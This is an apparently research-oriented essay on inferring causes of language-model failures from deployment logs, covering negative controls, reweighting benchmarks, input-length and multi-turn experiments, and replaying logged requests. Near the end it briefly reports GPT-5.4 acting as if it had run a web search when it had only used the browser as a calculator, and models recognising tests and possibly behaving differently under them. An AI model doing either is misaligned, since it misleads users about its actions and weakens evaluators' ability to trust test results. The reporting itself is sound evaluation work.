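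This approach suits log data better than the E-value when the condition is a quantity, such as the number of input tokens, or when the outcome is a score or a cost. It also suits analysts who have already run a linear regression and want the answer in percentage points. It is less intuitive when failures are rare. In the invented log, difficulty multiplies the failure rate by 10 but explains only 9.3% of the remaining variation in failure, so it could easily seem unimportant.

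### Negative controls

The methods so far show only how much a hidden confounder could bias an estimate. A negative control can detect one, because it tests for an association where there should be no effect. *Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) sets out two requirements. First, a control outcome must be something the condition can't affect, and a control condition must be something that can't affect the outcome. Second, the control must share the confounders of the comparison that the analyst cares about.

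*Double Negative Control Inference in Test-Negative Design Studies of Vaccine Effectiveness* describes an example from medicine in which older people vaccinated against flu went to hospital less often than unvaccinated people during the flu season, but the difference was virtually the same before the season began. The vaccine can't prevent flu that isn't yet circulating, so the vaccinated people were probably healthier to begin with.

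*The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) applies the idea to simulated users, which are language models prompted to play a person with a given description. Changing the experimental condition in the prompt may also change what sort of person the model plays. To test for this, the paper proposes asking the simulated users about stable traits missing from the description, such as demographics or beliefs. If their answers differ between conditions, the two groups differ in more than the condition.

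An operator could use the same logic to study failures in a log. The two examples that follow are proposals.

One way to detect confounding is to check an outcome that the condition can't affect. Suppose each request in the invented log comes from a different user, who also sent a short request a week earlier. If the difficulty of each user's tasks stays the same from week to week, last week's failure rate will be 12.8% for users who send a long input today and 3.8% for the rest. Today's input length can't have affected last week's answers, so the ratio of 3.4 between these rates is due to confounding.

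An analyst can look for a hidden cause by testing whether a condition that arises after an outcome predicts it. Suppose automated jobs each summarise a company's customer emails every week. Next week's input length can't cause a failure this week, and a failed summary is unlikely to change how much customers write. If next week's length still predicts this week's failures among jobs with equally long inputs this week, something lasting about the jobs, such as a difficult subject, probably affects both input length and failures.

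In the benchmark study by Cabrera and colleagues, the length of the reference solution predicted failure even though the models never saw that solution. The study therefore already has something close to a control condition.

A non-zero result shows that something other than the effect being studied can produce an association in the data. That could be confounding, but *Negative controls* (Penning de Vries and Groenwold, 2023) notes that selection, measurement error and missing data can have the same result. In the example with last week's requests, users might write longer inputs today because last week's answer was poor. The result also doesn't measure the bias in the main comparison. The ratio of 3.4 equals the confounding in the invented log only because every user's difficulty stays the same. If half the users instead brought a task of random difficulty each week, the control ratio would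 be about 2.0, while the confounding would still be 3.4.

If all users did so, the control ratio would be 1.0 and the confounding would still be 3.4. A null result therefore doesn't show that the main comparison is sound. The control may not share the important confounder, two biases may cancel, or there may be too little data to detect a difference. Bots and colleagues cite a review of 184 papers in which only 4.3% explained why the control should share the bias of the main comparison. They also warn that negative controls can miss biases that hide a real effect, such as faulty labels, and suggest positive controls for those. For instance, an operator could check whether labeled failures rose on days when a known bug was corrupting answers.

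With many negative controls, an analyst can estimate how large a spurious association usually is. An operator might calculate the apparent effects of 50 settings that can't influence a response, such as the colour theme or the notification sound. Suppose these effects average 1 percentage point, with a standard deviation of 2 points after allowing for sampling error. About 95% of such settings would then appear to change the failure rate by between −3 and +5 points, so an apparent effect of 4 points for a new retrieval setting would be unremarkable, however small its standard error. This assumes that the same biases affect the harmless settings and the retrieval setting. If users choose a theme by taste but turn on retrieval for their hardest tasks, the range will be too narrow.

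## When log estimates agree or clash with randomised tests

A randomised perturbation test sets one condition at random, or changes it on copies of the same input, and compares failures. It is the best available check on a log estimate. But the two can disagree even when the log estimate is unbiased, because each may be accurate for a different set of requests.

### One effect, several averages

In the invented log of 10,000 requests, long inputs do more harm on hard tasks than on easy ones, so the average effect depends on the mix:

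average effect in points = 1 + 9 × (share of hard tasks)

This gives 2.8 points for all traffic, where 20% of tasks are hard, and the 6.4 points that matching found for long inputs, where 60% are hard. A benchmark in which half the tasks are hard would give 5.5 points, and each of the three figures is correct for its own mix of tasks.

Before attributing a gap between the log and test estimates to bias, an analyst should reweight the test results to match the log's mix of tasks. Suppose 80% of the tasks in the log are easy, and an engineer tests 500 easy and 500 hard tasks, each once with a short input and once with a long one. Each task's weight is its group's share of the log divided by that group's share of the test, so easy tasks get a weight of 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 and hard tasks get 0.2/0.5 = 0.4.

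| Task difficulty | Tasks | Failures, short | Failures, long | Weight | Weighted failures, short | Weighted failures, long |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | 500 | 10 | 15 | 1.6 | 16 | 24 |
| Hard | 500 | 100 | 150 | 0.4 | 40 | 60 |
| All | 1,000 | 110 | 165 | | 56 | 84 |

The raw difference is 5.5 points, and the weighted difference is 2.8 points, the same as the standardised log estimate. To check the matched estimate instead, the engineer would use weights of 0.8 and 1.2, which give a difference of 6.4 points.

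Reweighting works only if the benchmark and the log record difficulty the same way, and if the benchmark contains every kind of task in the log. It can't correct for differences within a category, such as "hard" benchmark tasks that are harder than the "hard" tasks users bring. Such differences may explain part of the gap between the task lengths that METR and Anthropic reported for the same model.

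Some gaps are too large for the mix of tasks to explain. No combination of easy and hard tasks in the invented log has an average effect above 10 points. The analyst whose difficulty label was right 80% of the time got an adjusted estimate of 11.3 points, so that estimate must be biased.

Small gaps are harder to interpret. With 1,000 benchmark tasks, the standard error is about 1 point for the weighted test result and about 0.6 for the standardised log estimate, so the two could easily differ by 2 points by chance. Agreement with a small test is therefore weak support for a log estimate. The linear regression that gave 4.6 points would pass this check, although it is wrong for all traffic.

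The test may also change something different from what varies in the log. The easiest way to lengthen a prompt is to pad it with text that the task doesn't need. But a user may attach an 80-page contract because the question concerns clauses throughout it, and the model then has to read and combine those clauses. In the invented log, all the extra text is unnecessary. If half of the 1,200 hard tasks with long inputs needed every page, a padding test could still find an effect of 10 points, but a trimming tool would prevent only 60 failures on those tasks instead of 120.

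### Edited reviews and generated CVs

The most direct comparisons on language data concern how models classify or score text, not how often deployed systems fail. *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews. Crowdworkers edited them to change the verdict on one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) while keeping everything else the same, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. The true effect of an aspect on a sentiment model is the change in the model's output between two versions of the same review.

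Abraham and colleagues also estimated these effects from unpaired reviews, much as an analyst would from a log. The table gives the average error for BERT, an early language model that they trained to rate the reviews.

| Method | Two ratings (positive, negative) | Five ratings (stars) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Random guess | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Crude comparison | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Regression on all four aspects | 0.31 | 0.74 |
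| Matching on all four aspects | 0.19 | 0.81 |

With two ratings, the crude comparison was little better than guessing and matching removed most of its error, but matching had almost no advantage with five. The ranking also depended on how Abraham and colleagues measured error. When they scored only the direction of an effect, the crude comparison had an error of 0.64 on the two-rating task, lower than the 0.75 for matching.

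These errors have causes besides confounding. They are measured on individual reviews, and the crude method predicts the same effect for every review, so it does badly wherever effects vary. The edits also add noise. In 176 cases, two people edited the same review with the same goal, and most of the resulting pairs differed by no more than one star in overall rating.

Edits written by a language model did better than matching on CEBaB, but worse on a later benchmark, *LIBERTy*. To build it, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write interviews with nurses, medical forum posts and CVs from lists of traits. They then changed one trait, let the change affect the traits that depend on it, and had GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. With these rewritten texts as the standard, the best matching method had an average error of 0.34, compared with 0.55 for a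 language model that edited the original text.

Toker and colleagues suggest that models are good at imitating the human edits that CEBaB treats as the truth. In their CV data, an applicant's gender influences education and work experience, so the total effect of gender includes changes that a light edit might leave out. A log estimate can differ from the result of editing a prompt for the same reason. But matching had favourable conditions in *LIBERTy* because the candidates came from the same artificial process as the test texts, and an analyst of a real log can't be sure of a similar match.

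### Errors that rewriting adds

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, studied reward models, which score responses during the training of language models. Reward models seem to favour long responses, but long responses may differ from short ones in other ways. Reber and colleagues compared the usual estimate, the difference in average scores between long and short responses, with one based on responses that GPT-4o had rewritten to be longer or shorter. Across several leading reward models, the usual method estimated a much larger effect of length than the rewrites did. It also exaggerated the effects of complexity and helpfulness, but understated the effect of sentiment.

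Rewriting has its own bias, because GPT-4o also corrects typos without being asked. To show this, Reber and colleagues added typos to film reviews that began with a vowel, a trait that should not affect the score. One of these reviews scored −7.6, and GPT-4o's rewrite, which began with a consonant and had no typos, scored −5.6. Comparing the two would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points. GPT-4o then rewrote its own version to begin with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect of zero.

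For an input that was originally long, the double-rewrite estimate is

effect = outcome after shortening and lengthening again − outcome after shortening

Both versions have been through the rewriter, so its side effects cancel if they are the same in both directions and add a fixed amount to the outcome. The second condition may fail when the outcome is a failure rate. Suppose that rewriting a prompt also tidies it, which cuts any failure rate by a tenth. For hard tasks with long inputs in the invented log, the rates compared would be 30% and 18% with a single rewrite, an effect of 12 points, and 27% and 18% with a double rewrite, an effect of 9 points. The true effect is 10 points, so the double rewrite is closer but not exact, although its ratio of 1.5 is correct.

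Even a careful edit may change a model's answer only because it changes the text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model changed its answer on 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. They then revisited an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to the style of the text. With paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests remained significant. The same method found clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from short biographies, so it can still detect real effects.

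This problem is worse for counts of changed answers than for failure rates. If a paraphrase makes 7 of 100 answers wrong and corrects 7 others, it changes 14% of the answers but leaves the failure rate unchanged. An edit can still shift the failure rate by accident, and a placebo edit helps measure this shift.

*Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) uses a placebo in this way. Some systems rewrite retrieved documents before a model reads them, and answers improve. The rewritten text often states the correct answer outright, which might explain the improvement. To test this, the study masks the answer in the rewritten text, masks another stretch of text as a placebo, and subtracts the second effect from the first. The difference is the effect of losing the answer, without the disruption that any mask would cause.

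### Experiments on input length

Experiments on input length keep the problem the same and add text to it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, put filler between the facts of a problem and the question. They tested five models, all now old. When filler extended 1,000 general-knowledge problems to 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite 970 of them word for word, but its accuracy in answering was 24.2% lower than on the short versions. Accuracy also fell when the filler was blank space.

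Results varied among the larger models. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school mathematics and 1 point on general knowledge, while Gemini gained 6 points on school mathematics. The figures for Claude 3.5 are less trustworthy because the paper lists identical results for two different tasks.

In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) tested newer models on 400 Olympiad-level maths problems. The models saw each problem alone, after a long extract from Shakespeare's plays, or as the second problem in a conversation. The table shows the models' accuracy figures converted into failure rates.

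| Model | Problem alone | After Shakespeare | After another problem |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.5% | 32.2% | 33.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 27.3% | 33.0% | 29.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.2% | 36.0% | 30.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.2% | 19.7% | 17.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 25.2% | 29.2% | 27.2% |

The irrelevant text multiplied failures by 1.1 to 1.4. Rodionov and colleagues then ran 30 of the problems 50 times in each condition and found that most of the harm was on medium and hard problems, as in the invented log. An operator whose users mostly bring easy tasks should therefore expect a smaller effect, in percentage points, than these results suggest.

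The models also reasoned less when the input was long. For gpt-oss-120b, the average fell from about 24,000 tokens of reasoning per problem to about 12,000. Rodionov and colleagues also removed the last 64 tokens from finished reasoning and let a model continue. The model ended its reasoning 46% of the time with 16,000 tokens of irrelevant text in the prompt, compared with 21% without any. Reasoning length therefore seems to be an intermediate step between input length and failure, so an analyst who wants the total effect of input length should not adjust for reasoning length.

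The effect of prompt length depends on what text makes the prompt longer and on the work the model has to do. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) gave models many short items to process in one prompt and added seven copies of a sentence about green grass to each item. This more than doubled the average prompt length, but success rates stayed about the same.

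Cabrera and colleagues found a link between prompt length and failure, but this may only be because harder problems have longer prompts. *ProgramDistill* (2026), which tested nine models on programming tasks that required chains of dependent repairs, could compare runs of the same task. Longer chains generally came with longer prompts and more failures. Within a task, however, runs with larger prompts did slightly better, with a correlation of +0.11.

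That result doesn't contradict the padding experiments. Prompt size in *ProgramDistill* is an average over the steps of a run, so it reflects what the agent chose to read and how far it got. Stronger models may also read more. The comparison removes differences between tasks, but reverse causation and differences between models could still affect it.

### Experiments on conversation turns

In logs, longer conversations consistently have worse results. *MonitrLLM* found a gap in reported failures between conversations with and without follow-ups, but part of it may come from the mix of tasks, since people wrote follow-ups in 80.0% of coding and debugging conversations and only 30.8% of brainstorming ones. *Decoding Human-LLM Collaboration in Coding* (2025) found that declining satisfaction was the most common negative pattern in logged exchanges of three to five turns, and that conversations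 rarely recovered from a bad start.

*ThReadMed-QA* (2026) used patients' real questions and follow-ups but had current models answer them. GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 later in the thread, and GPT-4o's fell from 58.2 to 50.2. All 238 threads had at least three questions, so a change in the set of patients can't explain the fall over the first three questions, though follow-up questions may be harder than opening ones. The set of patients changes after the third question, and only 40 threads reached the sixth.

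*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) kept the task the same by splitting complete instructions into pieces that a simulated user revealed one at a time. Average performance fell from 90% to 65%, and it dropped even with only two turns. Newer work confirms the loss but finds that its size varies. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (2026), all five models did worse with split instructions. The losses were relatively large for every model on database tasks, but varied more between models on coding and mathematics. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) found the loss both with and without document retrieval. Searching with all of the user's messages, instead of only the latest one, improved average results for six of seven retrieval methods.

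If performance is read as a success rate, splitting instructions into pieces raised the failure rate from 10% to 35%, a factor of 3.5. In *MonitrLLM*'s data, conversations with follow-ups had 2.5 times the failure rate of single exchanges. The similarity of these ratios is weak evidence that follow-ups cause failures, because in the logs failures may also prompt follow-ups. Only the splitting experiment rules this out, because it fixed the number of pieces in advance. Other kinds of extra turn do less harm. In Rodionov and colleagues' experiment, an unrelated earlier problem raised failure rates by 0.3 to 7.5 percentage points.

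None of these studies estimates the effect of length or number of turns from a deployment log and then randomises the same condition on the same system, so the size of the bias in such log estimates remains unknown. An operator could measure it for length by trimming a randomly chosen half of long inputs for a few weeks and comparing the result with an estimate made from the earlier log alone.

### The record in medicine, advertising and job training

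Other fields have made this comparison many times. In medicine, the RCT-DUPLICATE project used insurance claims to imitate randomised drug trials. *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results*, a later analysis, reports that the project covered 32 trials and three US databases, and chose trials whose treatments, patients and main outcomes the claims could measure. The main results, published in 2023, showed a correlation of 0.82 between the trials' estimates and those from the claims. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the researchers could imitate closely and 0.53 for the rest.

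Less selective reviews found weaker agreement. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials* examined 106 pairs of a trial and an observational study designed to imitate it, and describes the agreement as moderate. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combined 29 reviews. The median ratio of the observational estimate to the trial estimate was 0.92, but 43.2% of the comparisons had extreme differences, and 17.6% had statistically significant differences in opposite directions. The median is therefore little help to someone relying on a single study, because errors in individual studies can cancel out across many.

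Results from advertising are more pessimistic, and the data behind them look more like an AI company's logs. In 2023, Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer compared 663 randomised experiments at Facebook with estimates from the company's own records, which had more than 5,000 features for each user. For outcomes such as purchases, the median increase from advertising was 5% in the experiments, 24% using double machine learning and 64% using propensity score matching. In an earlier comparison of 15 campaigns by Gordon and colleagues, observational methods also often failed to reproduce the experimental results.

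The best-known test in economics is LaLonde's 1986 study of a job-training programme that had assigned places at random. LaLonde replaced the experiment's control group with people from national surveys and found that the usual methods could not reliably reproduce the experimental result. For a subset of the men often used in later research, the experiment showed a gain of about $1,800 in yearly earnings. A crude comparison of the same trainees with men from one of the surveys shows a loss of about $15,200, because the trainees were already much poorer before the programme.

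Imbens and Xu recently reassessed these data with modern methods. When they compared only people with similar characteristics, the methods gave stable estimates, some of them close to the experimental one. But a placebo test also found "effects" of the training on earnings from before it began, so the estimates that matched the experiment may have done so partly by luck.

Observational studies agreed better with trials when both addressed the same question. In the review of 106 pairs, better agreement was associated with a design closer to the trial's, better measurement of patients' initial condition and of outcomes, and records linked from several sources. The later analysis of RCT-DUPLICATE attributed much of the disagreement to three features that claims data can't reproduce well: treatment that begins in hospital, patients who stop existing drugs when they join a trial, and drugs that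 take a long time to work. In those cases, the two studies often estimated different effects.

How people come to receive the treatment also matters. Facebook's software chooses whom to show an advertisement partly by predicting who will respond, so the people who see it would have differed from the rest even without seeing it. Adjusting for more features doesn't solve this if the choice also depends on something the analyst can't reconstruct.

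A similar problem arises when a model calls a tool because it predicts it will need one, or when a router chooses the model it predicts will succeed. Log estimates should be more accurate when comparing two similar default settings, especially if the analyst uses each user's first request and the same judge for both. These expectations rest on analogy, since no comparable body of evidence exists for AI failures.

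### Replaying logged requests

Operators can run a randomised perturbation test on real user requests through replay, which means rerunning stored requests with one condition changed. The operator of the invented log could rerun all 2,000 long inputs twice, once in full and once without the unnecessary text, and would find the same 6.4-point effect as matching did. Each request is compared with itself, so task difficulty and user habits can't differ between the groups. The mix of tasks is also the same as in the log.

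The engineer should rerun both versions instead of comparing the new responses with the logged ones, because the model, system prompt or tools may have changed since the logs were recorded. The same judge should grade both sets of responses, though replay doesn't correct a judge that misses more failures on long inputs. Anthropic's test of individual lines in Claude Code's system prompt also changed one thing at a time, though on evaluation tasks rather than logged inputs.

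OpenAI has used replay to forecast how new models will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They kept each conversation up to a user's message, had a new model write the next response, and used another model to label misbehaviour. After the release, they labelled real traffic in the same way.

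For GPT-5.4, OpenAI tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour and committed to its predictions before looking at the real rates. It also examined earlier releases. Replay predicted the direction of the change in 12 of the 13 cases where the rate of forbidden content had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. An older set of tests predicted 7 correctly. Its prompts also came from real users, but OpenAI had selected them because models had failed on them, so they represented a different population.

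Replay did less well when compared with simply assuming that nothing would change. For GPT-5.4, it beat that assumption in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It also greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

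Williams and colleagues traced such errors by replaying GPT-5.4 on conversations from its own deployment. Because the model was the same, any difference from the logged rates had to come mainly from the replay environment. This check works like a placebo edit, and any operator can run it before trusting a replay. The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

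The study also notes that models can often tell when they are being tested, which is another reason benchmark results may differ from logs. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own work, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.1% of the replayed conversations and 5.4% of the real ones. If a model behaves differently when it notices a test, reweighting a benchmark's tasks won't make the results match the log.

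Outsiders can replay public conversations. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024, the forecasts were typically wrong by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent ChatGPT traffic. The ChatGPT traffic left out business customers, users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data, and conversations with attached files. Conversations with attachments probably include many of the longest inputs, so this traffic would be a poor choice for studying input length.

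### Later turns, tools and missing tasks

Replay is most reliable for a single response. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) generated new responses for every round of 350 real conversations, but the users' later messages were replies to the original answers. The more a change improves the first answer, the less those later messages fit the new conversation. For example, if a user wrote "you forgot the second column" and the new answer includes that column, the next step of the replay tests how the model handles a complaint that no longer applies.

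An engineer could have a language model play the user instead. But this can bring back the confounding that *The Illusion of Intervention* describes, because the model reads the experimental condition before it fills in the simulated person's missing traits. The model may invent a more impatient person when the answer is curt than when it is polite. Williams and colleagues found no clear gain from simulating several turns, but they measured misbehaviour in a single response. A study of whether users finish long tasks would depend much more on the simulated turns.

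Tools create another difficulty because files, websites and databases change after the original session. Letting an untested model act on live systems could also cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues had a language model imitate the tools' outputs in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code from that time, examples of past tool outputs and read-only access to some services.

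A second model was then used to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It picked the simulated session as the real one 11.6% of the time with the basic simulator and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, with all the extra information. But a realistic reply can still be wrong, as when a simulated test suite reports success for code that would have failed the real tests.

Replay also can't include requests that nobody sent. In the version of the invented log where users hold back half of their hard tasks with long inputs until a better model arrives, replaying the logged half on that model would predict a 15% failure rate, but the rate in the new log would be 25%.
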